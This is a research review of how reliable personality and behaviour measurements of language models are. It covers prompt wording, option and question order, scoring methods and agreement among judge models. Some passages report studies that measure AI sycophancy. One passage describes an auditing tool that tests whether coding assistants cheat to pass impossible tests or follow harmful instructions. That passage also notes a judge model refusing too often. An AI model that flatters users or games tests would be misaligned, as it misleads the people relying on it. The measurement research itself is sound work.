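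As with repeated sampling, changes in the answers to single items can cancel out in the trait score. The three templates changed the answer to 25.9% of TRAIT items for Mistral-7B-instruct and 29.3% for GPT-3.5. Mistral's extraversion score was still almost constant, at 31.6, 32.0 and 31.5 out of 100, but GPT-3.5's neuroticism score was 24.2 and 25.8 under two templates and 59.2 under the third. A study of wording should therefore report the trait scores under each version as well as the share of changed answers.

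### Newer models and fine-tuning

Some newer models appear less sensitive to how the instructions are worded. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares two sets of instructions that are matched in meaning and have the same response options. The scored answers of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little between the two sets. Other models' answers changed more, in some cases more in one language than in another.

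The effect also depended on the questionnaire. Scores changed most on a test of moral values, while the number of non-answers changed most on a 50-item Big Five test. In Lee and colleagues' data, OLMo-7B refused to answer 98% of the 44 statements in the Big Five Inventory under one template and none under the other two. The first template would therefore leave one usable answer.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models by expressing the log-odds of the correct answer as a sum of contributions from combinations of words. One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched one model from the right answer to a wrong one. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together hardly changed, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell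 from 0.52 to −0.06.

Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model processed the two prompts the same way. Qin and colleagues found that models were less sensitive when they were larger, had supervised fine-tuning, or were given worked examples in the prompt. Models that use all their parameters for every token were also generally less sensitive than those that use only some. The tests had correct answers, so these patterns may not hold for trait scores.

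It is less clear whether fine-tuning stabilises trait scores. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on essays by people with known Big Five profiles. They then asked each model to answer a questionnaire as if it had one of 32 personalities, covering every combination of high and low on the five traits, using three prompts with different answer formats. They report that fine-tuning reduced the variability of the answers by about 15% to 33%, and conclude that it makes the models more reliable to evaluate.

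Their main figures, however, are variances across the 32 personalities under a single prompt, so they do not isolate the effect of rephrasing. For GPT-3.5, the variances under the three prompts fell from 1.80, 1.52 and 1.81 to 1.23, 1.24 and 1.30. But a model that plays these personalities well should answer very differently as an introvert and as an extrovert. If the personalities are the object of measurement, some of this variance is true-score variance, and losing it could make the scores less reliable. A direct test would keep the personality fixed and compare its scores across prompts.

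The fine-tuned models also played the personalities poorly. They reproduced all five traits for at most 3 of the 32 profiles, when guessing would get one on average. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the robustness of GPT-4o's Big Five answers under assigned personas fell by 77% after one kind of fine-tuning and by 57% after another, which is a reason not to expect fine-tuning in general to make answers stable. The paper measured robustness by repeating questions with the same wording, so this result doesn't show how much rephrasing would change the answers.

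### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the program that reads the answers. If a new prompt leads a model to write "the second option" where the program expects "B", the program may mark a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard tests), using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer labels but not the task.

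One study compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions across different prompt templates. The first used the probabilities that the model gave to the options, and the second had a judge model compare the reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with the probability method, a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

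Switching to a judge model also made the ranking of models steadier. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The correlation barely changed on a mathematics test (0.96 either way), where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

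People then checked a sample of 50 questions per benchmark. For 73% of the questions overall, the answers under all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong, but on GPQA Diamond this was true of only 52%. So some real sensitivity to the template remains after better scoring. As with TRAIT, its effects partly cancel out in the total score. In the ARC-Challenge sample, 14% of questions had both right and wrong answers, although Gemma 2's accuracy on the full test barely changed.

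How answers are recorded can also affect trait scores. A judge model can score "mostly true of me" as 4 on a five-point scale, while a program with fixed rules may not. But a judge model can't help much when the program can already score nearly every answer, as it could in Contreras's study.

The finding that models' underlying answers are stable is harder to apply to trait scores. When a model has learned a fact, that fact favors the same answer however the question is worded. No comparable fact determines its rating of "I love to help others", and if its probabilities are split between 3 and 4, a slight rewording may change the rating. Hua and colleagues also had a reference answer for every question, whereas a judge model rating a trait has none and must estimate how much of the trait a reply shows.

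### From multiple choice to open-ended answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) turned 220 multiple-choice items from five benchmarks into open-ended questions, a change that none of the 12 templates made. Five models answered each version of each item in two ways, once through a single request and once through a set-up that combined three answers to the full question, for a total of 4,400 evaluations. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers, with differences in percentage points calculated before rounding.

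| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion (sycophancy) | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ) | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on facts about AI, where the difference was small and not statistically significant. But Gringras used a program to extract the multiple-choice answers and a judge model to assess the open-ended ones. The differences therefore combine the effect of the format on the models with the effect of the scoring method, and the experiment can't separate them. An audit of 30 open-ended answers about social bias found no sign of lenient judging, but that is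 a small sample from one benchmark.

An evenly lenient judge model would not explain the sycophancy results, because the difference varied so much between models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 |

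GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model with multiple choice, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic with open-ended answers, so the format did not change every model's score by the same amount. Gringras suggests that seeing the sycophantic option may make a model more likely to choose it. Scoring both versions with the same judge model would test this idea better.

The format can also change how well a test distinguishes between models. On the social-bias items, the models' scores spanned 6.7 points with multiple choice but only 2.5 points with open-ended answers, where every model scored close to 100%. When scores vary less between models, the same amount of error results in lower reliability.

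Converting a question to another format can spoil it. Three of the 50 general-knowledge items referred to options that the open-ended version no longer included. When Gringras removed these items, the advantage of multiple choice in single requests fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

A question's format can also change without the tester noticing. In the main part of Gringras's study, one set-up had the model split each question into smaller tasks, answer them separately and combine the results. Safety scores were 7.3 points lower than with single requests. Records showed that the answer options rarely reached the separate tasks, so the model was often answering an open-ended version of a multiple-choice question. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on social bias and misconceptions. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models, but none in Llama 4 Maverick. The new prompts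 also told the models to consider the options, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

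## Does the order of the answer options or of the questions matter?

A model answering a multiple-choice question may favour the first option, or the one labelled A, whatever that option says. If the researcher uses the same layout throughout, this bias is a systematic error. The order of the questions can also change the answers, but only when the model can see the earlier part of the test.

### Telling a preference from an answer

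The first option in a list is usually labelled A, so a model that chooses it too often may prefer either the position or the label. Rating scales have the same problem. If a model rates the statement "I love to help others" as 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), it may be responding to the statement, but it may also favour the last option or the number 5. The table shows the answer each tendency would produce under four layouts.

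| Layout | Options, first to last | Answer follows the content | Model prefers the last place | Model prefers the number 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 = strongly disagree … 5 = strongly agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| List reversed | 5 = strongly agree … 1 = strongly disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Numbers reversed | 5 = strongly disagree … 1 = strongly agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
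| Words reversed | 1 = strongly agree … 5 = strongly disagree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

Reversing the whole list of answer options reveals a preference for a position, and reversing only the numbers reveals a preference for a label. Reversing only the words reveals both preferences but doesn't separate them. Researchers often use this layout anyway because the numbers still run from 1 to 5. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), for example, uses both this layout and the original order to compare models' survey answers with people's.

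Real models usually mix these tendencies, so a researcher has to compare how often each answer occurs under each layout.

### Earlier studies of option order

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on questions that have correct answers. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its score on a general-knowledge test rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

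To separate the effect of an option's position from that of its letter, they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and in another test removed them. They measured bias by how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5's accuracy was 5.5 percentage points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the bias came mainly from a preference for certain letters. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling and found that its effect varied too widely between models to support this conclusion. Some models in the original data also had a strong bias without letters.

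Studies of survey questions disagree about which answer position models favour. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found a preference for option A, especially in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (2025), Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and all nine favoured the last option. According to *QSTN* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. In *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last, so no single correction will suit every model.

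Option order has a smaller but still measurable effect on recent models. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, then reversed the order of the word labels while keeping the numbers in place. With greedy decoding, the rating changed for 8.5% of sentences with GPT-5.4 and for 19.5% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and with Llama 4 Maverick.

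Some of these changes may be due to chance, so they also compared reversing the scale with asking again, both at temperature 0.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reversing changed 10.5% of ratings and asking again changed none. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the figures were 15.5% and 13.5%. Reversing changed significantly more ratings than asking again in six of the ten models. Trait items have no correct answer, so the effect on them could be larger. Lee and colleagues found that a new option order changed about a third of the answers on TRAIT.

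### A depression inventory in reverse

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reversing the answer options on a complete questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory. It has 21 questions with four options each, numbered 0 to 3, and higher numbers indicate more severe depression. They reversed the order of the options and renumbered them, so that 3 marked the least depressed answer. They then converted the answers back to the usual scale before comparing scores.

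They tested GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Qwen model at temperature 1. They asked each question separately and told the model to answer as a man or woman with a given name. They collected 5,250 answers per model, or 250 complete passes through the inventory, so sampling error in the averages should be small.

With the answer options in the usual order, Qwen scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range for a mild mood disturbance, and Llama in the range for moderate depression. With the options reversed, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly, enough to move them into different severity categories, while Qwen's score rose slightly.

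A model that tends to choose the last option, or the number 3, will score too high in the usual order and too low in the reversed one. The results for GPT-4o mini and Llama fit this pattern. The experiment cannot separate the effects of position and number, because both changed together. The lower score in the reversed order is not necessarily correct, because the same preference may be pushing it down.

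Changing the order of the options shifted the three models' scores by different amounts and in different directions, so the gap between Llama and Qwen depended partly on that order.

### What counterbalancing can remove

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means putting every option in each position equally often. With two options, the researcher asks each question in both orders and averages the results. For more options, Zheng and colleagues describe a method that avoids trying every order. The researcher moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats this until every option has been in every position. Five options then need five orders instead of 120.

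Researchers often vary the order of a rating scale only by reversing it, because a scale that starts in the middle and jumps from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" is confusing. But reversal leaves the midpoint in the middle, so it cannot correct for a preference for middle positions. *SCOPE* found signs of such a preference in Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five-option questions.

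Whether counterbalancing works also depends on the kind of preference. Suppose a model choosing between a cautious option and a bold one would pick the cautious one 60% of the time if position had no effect. The table gives the percentage of cautious choices in two cases.

| Effect of coming first | Cautious option first | Cautious option second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points to either option | 70 | 50 | 60 |
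| Adds 20 points to the cautious option but 5 to the bold one | 80 | 55 | 67.5 |

The average of the two orders is correct if coming first helps both options equally. If the benefit depends on what the options say (a long option might gain more than a short one, for example), the average can be wrong, here by 7.5 points, and repeating both orders does not remove the error. Averaging over many scenarios helps only if the errors go in different directions.

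Averaging the results from both orders may not exactly cancel a preference for one position, even if the preference treats both options alike, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Zheng and colleagues assume that a preference multiplies the probability that an option would otherwise have. Suppose the content alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for the cautious option, or 90%, and that coming first triples an option's odds. The odds become 27 to 1 (96.4%) when the cautious option comes first and 3 to 1 (75%) when it comes second. The average of these percentages is 85.7%, which is below the original 90%. The geometric mean of the odds is √(27 × 3), or 9, which gives the correct 90%.

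Their correction method, PriDe, uses this assumption to estimate a model's preference from a small sample of questions and remove it from the answers to the rest. Wang and colleagues found that PriDe did not reduce the effect of reversing labels in their rating tasks, so the assumption may not hold there.

Counterbalancing can also make a model without a real answer look balanced. A model that always chooses the first of two options will score 50%, just like a model that makes the cautious choice in half of the scenarios whatever the order. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* similarly found that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, chose every option about equally often once their answers were averaged over all orders. Didenko and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of items on which the choice changes with the order.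 That share would be 100% for the model that always chooses the first option and zero for the model that ignores the order.

Didenko and colleagues presented the answer options in a fixed order in their own test of cultural values. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that a program could classify, the option that raised the score came second, so a model that tended to choose second options would score too high on most of the test. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records do not include the number of items, the models or the size of the effect. They plan to test some of the models again in both orders.

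Telling the model to ignore the order did little or nothing to reduce order bias in two studies. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's bias was 6.1 points with the instruction and 5.5 without it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found almost no benefit for judge models.

### When earlier questions change later answers

Human surveys have order effects too. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people who were asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. Among those who were asked about Gore first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% for Clinton. Gore's lead over Clinton was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

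Question order can affect a language model's answers only if the earlier questions are still in its prompt, so it doesn't matter when each question starts a new conversation. In a continuing conversation, the model computes each answer from text that includes all its earlier answers. A model's preference for certain answer labels can also complicate tests of question order. Kang asked a small Qwen model pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders, and changing which label stood for "yes" altered several of the results.

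Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) studied question order in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collecting more than two million answers. Their test framework, PERSIST, combines the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory with 27 statements on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model rates one statement at a time from 1 to 5, normally with its earlier ratings still in the conversation.

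The methods section lists 29 models, but the abstract gives the number as 25. The main comparisons used 23 of them, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Only the experiments on reasoning used the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models.

Each model in the main comparison answered the questions in 250 random orders at temperature zero. Tosato and colleagues calculated how much each statement's rating varied across the orders. Larger models' ratings varied less, but the standard deviation was still above 0.3 points in models with over 400 billion parameters, of which the main comparison included only one, Llama 3.1 405B. A model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it rated a statement 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the tenth.

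They also used 100 paraphrases of each statement, which a large Qwen model wrote and two of the researchers checked. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing produced significantly more variation than reordering. In the 19 smaller models, the difference was not significant.

One study tested the effect of conversation history by comparing ratings of paraphrased statements in one continuing conversation with ratings in separate conversations. History made the smaller models' ratings more variable and the four larger models' ratings less variable (p < 0.001 for both). Four models could not give such a low p-value if each counted as one observation, so the test must have treated individual statements as observations. The result is therefore stronger evidence about these four models than about large models in general.

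Ratings also varied more when models wrote out their reasoning than when the same or similar models did not, and the GPT-OSS models' ratings varied more at higher reasoning settings. Yet most GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models gave a higher probability to the rating they chose. Both can happen if the reasoning differs by chance between runs. One run may argue for a rating of 3 and another for a 5, and each argument then makes its rating almost certain. These experiments used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at zero, so the variation reflects both question order and sampling.

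Two other changes had less consistent effects. Rewriting the statements to suit language models ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") did not significantly change the variation. Instructing the models to adopt a Buddhist monk persona reduced it, while a persona based on schizophrenia increased it and an antisocial persona made no significant difference.

### Why some models are more sensitive than others

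Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, found that question order affected some models' scores much more than others'. They presented 120 Big Five statements in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly in all three orders, but the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the statements were grouped by trait.

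Another experiment by Sandhan and colleagues suggests that models are sensitive to which questions come first because they copy their earlier answers. The models normally chose the middle option for only two or three of the 120 statements. When the conversation history was changed so that the model appeared to have always chosen the middle option, the two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 statements, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time.

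Sandhan and colleagues say the GPT models resist because they have an intrinsic personality, but the experiment shows only that these models copy less. The two models' trait scores were steady across question orders, but they changed substantially, and more than any other model's, between separate questions and a continuing conversation.

History also affected how consistently the models answered when the options changed order or the statements were reworded. The table gives the percentage of the 120 statements that received the same score in all three versions.

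| Model | Option order, separate questions | Option order, one conversation | Paraphrase, separate questions | Paraphrase, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.7 | 59.2 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.0 | 90.8 | 54.2 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.7 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.2 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 25.8 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 35.8 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
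| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.2 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 63.3 |

In the paraphrase results, history made the smallest Llama model less consistent and the two larger ones more consistent, which agrees with the results of Tosato and colleagues. However, each figure comes from only three runs, and a model that keeps repeating an early answer will look consistent even if it gave that answer by chance.

### Do unstable answers mean an unstable trait?

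Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. Their significance tests of variability, however, concern ratings of single statements. As with rewording, how much of the variation survives in the trait score depends on whether the ratings move together. If n ratings each have a standard deviation s across question orders, and any two correlate at r, the standard deviation of their average is:

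s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Suppose a trait has nine statements, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the models' true scores on the trait have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If each model answers in one random order, question order alone would limit the reliability as follows.

| Correlation between ratings across orders | Standard deviation of the trait score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
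| 0 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The same variation in single answers can therefore go with very different reliabilities. Some correlation is likely in a continuing conversation, because an unusual early rating can affect all the later ones. But averaging over ten random orders would raise even the lowest reliability in the table to about 0.95.

Individual answers can also change without much effect on a ranking. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model choose one statement from each of many pairs, then combined the choices into a score for each statement. In two studies, reversing the order within pairs changed 8.8% and 8.5% of the choices, while repeating identical requests changed only 1.4%. The scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.982.

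When models' scores shift, their ranking may or may not change. Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of their 20 models stayed broadly the same across topics and roles, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But they also cite a study by Trhlik and colleagues of nine models in five settings, in which agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the trait, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither result is about question order.

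The data from Tosato and colleagues also give little reason to attribute the variation to architecture. Variation fell as model size increased within families of similar design, and prompting a model to play a Buddhist monk reduced it without changing the model. However, they note that larger models give more extreme ratings, which leaves less room on the scale for variation.

Tosato and colleagues rightly worry about rare, large departures from a model's usual behaviour, since an average over many answers does little to reassure a user who will see only one. Questionnaires may be a poor way to find these departures. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested models playing assigned personas in long conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' self-ratings rose by at most 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings of the most strongly expressed personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending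 on how the prompt described the persona.

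## How much error does the judge model add?

A judge model is also a language model, so its ratings vary for many of the same reasons as the answers it rates. Its rating of an answer may change when the researcher runs it again or rewords its instructions. Two judge models may also disagree, either because one gives higher ratings overall or because they differ on particular answers. Taking more votes from the same judge reduces only the error from random variation between runs.

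### Four errors and what reduces them

Suppose a user shares a weak poem, the model replies "This is wonderful", and a judge rates the reply for sycophancy from 1 to 10.

| Error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The judge gives the reply 6, then 7 | More votes, or more answers |
| The judge's prompt | The judge gives 6 under one set of instructions and 8 under another | Several sets of instructions |
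| Severity | One judge rates every reply a point higher than another judge does | More judges |
| Disagreement about particular answers | The judges have the same average, but only one counts praise for a poem as flattery | More judges, and often more answers |

If a judge is equally harsh on every model, its harshness matters only when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold or with a score from a study that used a different judge.

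Disagreements about particular answers partly cancel out over many answers, but a judge's bias toward one model's style does not, because it raises that model's scores on most of its answers.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 16.7% of the variance in essay grades to differences in judges' severity and 14.3% to their disagreements about particular essays. Adjusting for each judge's severity would therefore leave nearly half of the error from judges.

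### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which two judges give the same verdict. This is misleading for a rare trait, because two judges who seldom flag anything will agree on most answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept its own rate of flagging but flagged answers independently of the other. Suppose two judges each flag 6 of 100 answers:

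| | Judge B flags | Judge B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge A does not flag | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Two judges each flag 6 of the same 100 answers, and they agree on 92 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on a fraction 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887 of the answers, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Kappa is low because the judges often disagree about which answers to flag, and the flagged answers matter most here. When one judge flags an answer, the other flags it only a third of the time.

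Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with more than two judges, missing ratings and ordered scales. It is a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha. For both kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement.

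### Asking the same judge again

Most of the evidence on repeated verdicts comes from general tests of judging, in which a judge picks the better of two answers or rates their overall quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1.

When a judge evaluated the same pair repeatedly, an average of 13.6% of its verdicts differed from its most common one. These differences were concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

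This was a hard test because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The judges' average ratings for the two sides were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also changed at random between trials, so a judge that favoured answers in one position would look inconsistent even if there were no randomness in its own choices.

Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 votes to see how many are needed for a stable verdict. One vote matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Three votes raised this to about 90% and 11 votes to 95%. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 votes.

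The judges also rated each answer individually 50 times. Variation between ratings of the same answer made up 44.7% of the total variance, and a single rating had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. The reliability of a single rating was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini. Nearly all the answers were good, so the same judges would probably be more reliable on a more varied set.

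A judge model can still be wrong when most of its repeated votes agree. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested juries made up of repeated votes from one judge. On a deliberately tricky set of comparisons, a small Qwen judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Its errors were highly correlated across votes, so if it got a comparison wrong once, it usually got it wrong again.

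Haldar and Hockenmaier found a somewhat larger benefit when three judges checked summaries for factual consistency with an article. Taking the majority verdict from each judge's three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over the average single run. Turning off sampling made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than the average single run. Their judges were less consistent than Yagubyan's figures might suggest. When comparing conversations, the best of the three gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time, and its Krippendorff's alpha across runs was 0.56.

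When answers take little compute to generate, judging a new answer to a new item usually improves a trait score more than judging the same answer twice, because it also reduces the error from the choice of items. Repeated votes on the same answer are more useful when the verdict on each answer matters.

### The judge's own instructions

Yagubyan also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and tried both versions on ten of the pairs with each of two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 votes, so some of these changes could be due to chance on nearly tied pairs.

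The labels on the rating scale can also affect a judge's accuracy. According to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), replacing ordinary numbers with Roman numerals usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to the reference scores, but generally made those of DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen judges less accurate. The judges also differed in which scores they tended to give. A researcher therefore can't assume that the best format for one judge will be the best for another.

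The scale descriptions strongly affected the judges' scores in a study of sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal on scales from 1 to 5, and three more judges rescored 1,200 of them. The instructions described only the scores 1, 3 and 5. Across the four judges, just 0.8% to 3.3% of sycophancy scores were 2 or 4, so the five-point scale worked almost like a three-point one.

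*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the effect of the judge's prompt from the quality of the answers. The researchers make three small changes to the prompt: adding typos, adding line breaks and replacing words with synonyms. They then fit a statistical model in which each answer has one underlying quality, but each version of the prompt has its own thresholds between scores. If the thresholds differ between versions, the prompt is changing the ratings. They treat a larger rewrite of the prompt as a new instrument that needs its own check.

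### Consistent judges with a strong bias

A judge's verdicts can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be biased. In the largest test of this, a general one, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026, *Reliability without Validity*) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of questions, all at temperature zero. They measured test-retest reliability by asking the judge again, and position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. With no position bias, the first answer would win half the time.

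Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study. It also had the largest position bias, at 0.192, so the first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family, had a bias of only 0.002.

High test-retest reliability is unsurprising at temperature zero, and it doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge can favor the same position every time. The remedy, as with multiple-choice options, is to show the judge both orders. A judge that rates one reply at a time can't have position bias, but it may have other consistent biases that repeating the rating won't reveal.

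Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement with people was much higher than kappa. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. If three possible verdicts were used equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties may explain some of the remaining gap, because the raw percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa probably includes them, and judges may handle ties badly.

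A judge's performance on one test was a poor guide to its performance on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but 20th of 21 on a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Neither result shows how well it would rate sycophancy.

### How closely judges agree about traits

Yagubyan's two judges chose the same majority verdict for 22 of the 29 pairs (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. Each verdict was based on 50 votes, so most of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between the judges. In three of the seven disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

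Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about traits in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri, an automated testing tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 10. They first tried Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused too often, so they averaged the ratings of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M2.5.

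The scenarios tested whether coding assistants would endorse a faulty change to please the user (sycophancy), cheat to pass impossible tests (reward hacking) or carry out harmful instructions. The judges also rated how realistic each scenario was. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for all three judges and the rank correlation for each pair.

| Rating | Alpha | GLM and Kimi | GLM and MiniMax | Kimi and MiniMax |
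|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Reward hacking | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Harmful compliance | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Realism, sycophancy scenarios | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Realism, reward-hacking scenarios | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Realism, harmful-compliance scenarios | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The judges agreed fairly well about behaviour, and GLM and Kimi agreed closely. The judges hardly agreed at all about realism, which Slater and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of the realism ratings.

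Their data give this explanation some support. In the sycophancy scenarios, average realism stayed between 8.1 and 8.8 across models and set-ups, and GLM's and Kimi's ratings correlated at only 0.24. In the reward-hacking scenarios, the averages ranged from 6.3 to 8.6, and the correlation rose to 0.68. Alpha was still only 0.15 there, partly because of MiniMax and perhaps because some judges rated more generously than others, which alpha counts as disagreement but a rank correlation ignores. Either way, these realism ratings are a poor way to tell scenarios apart.

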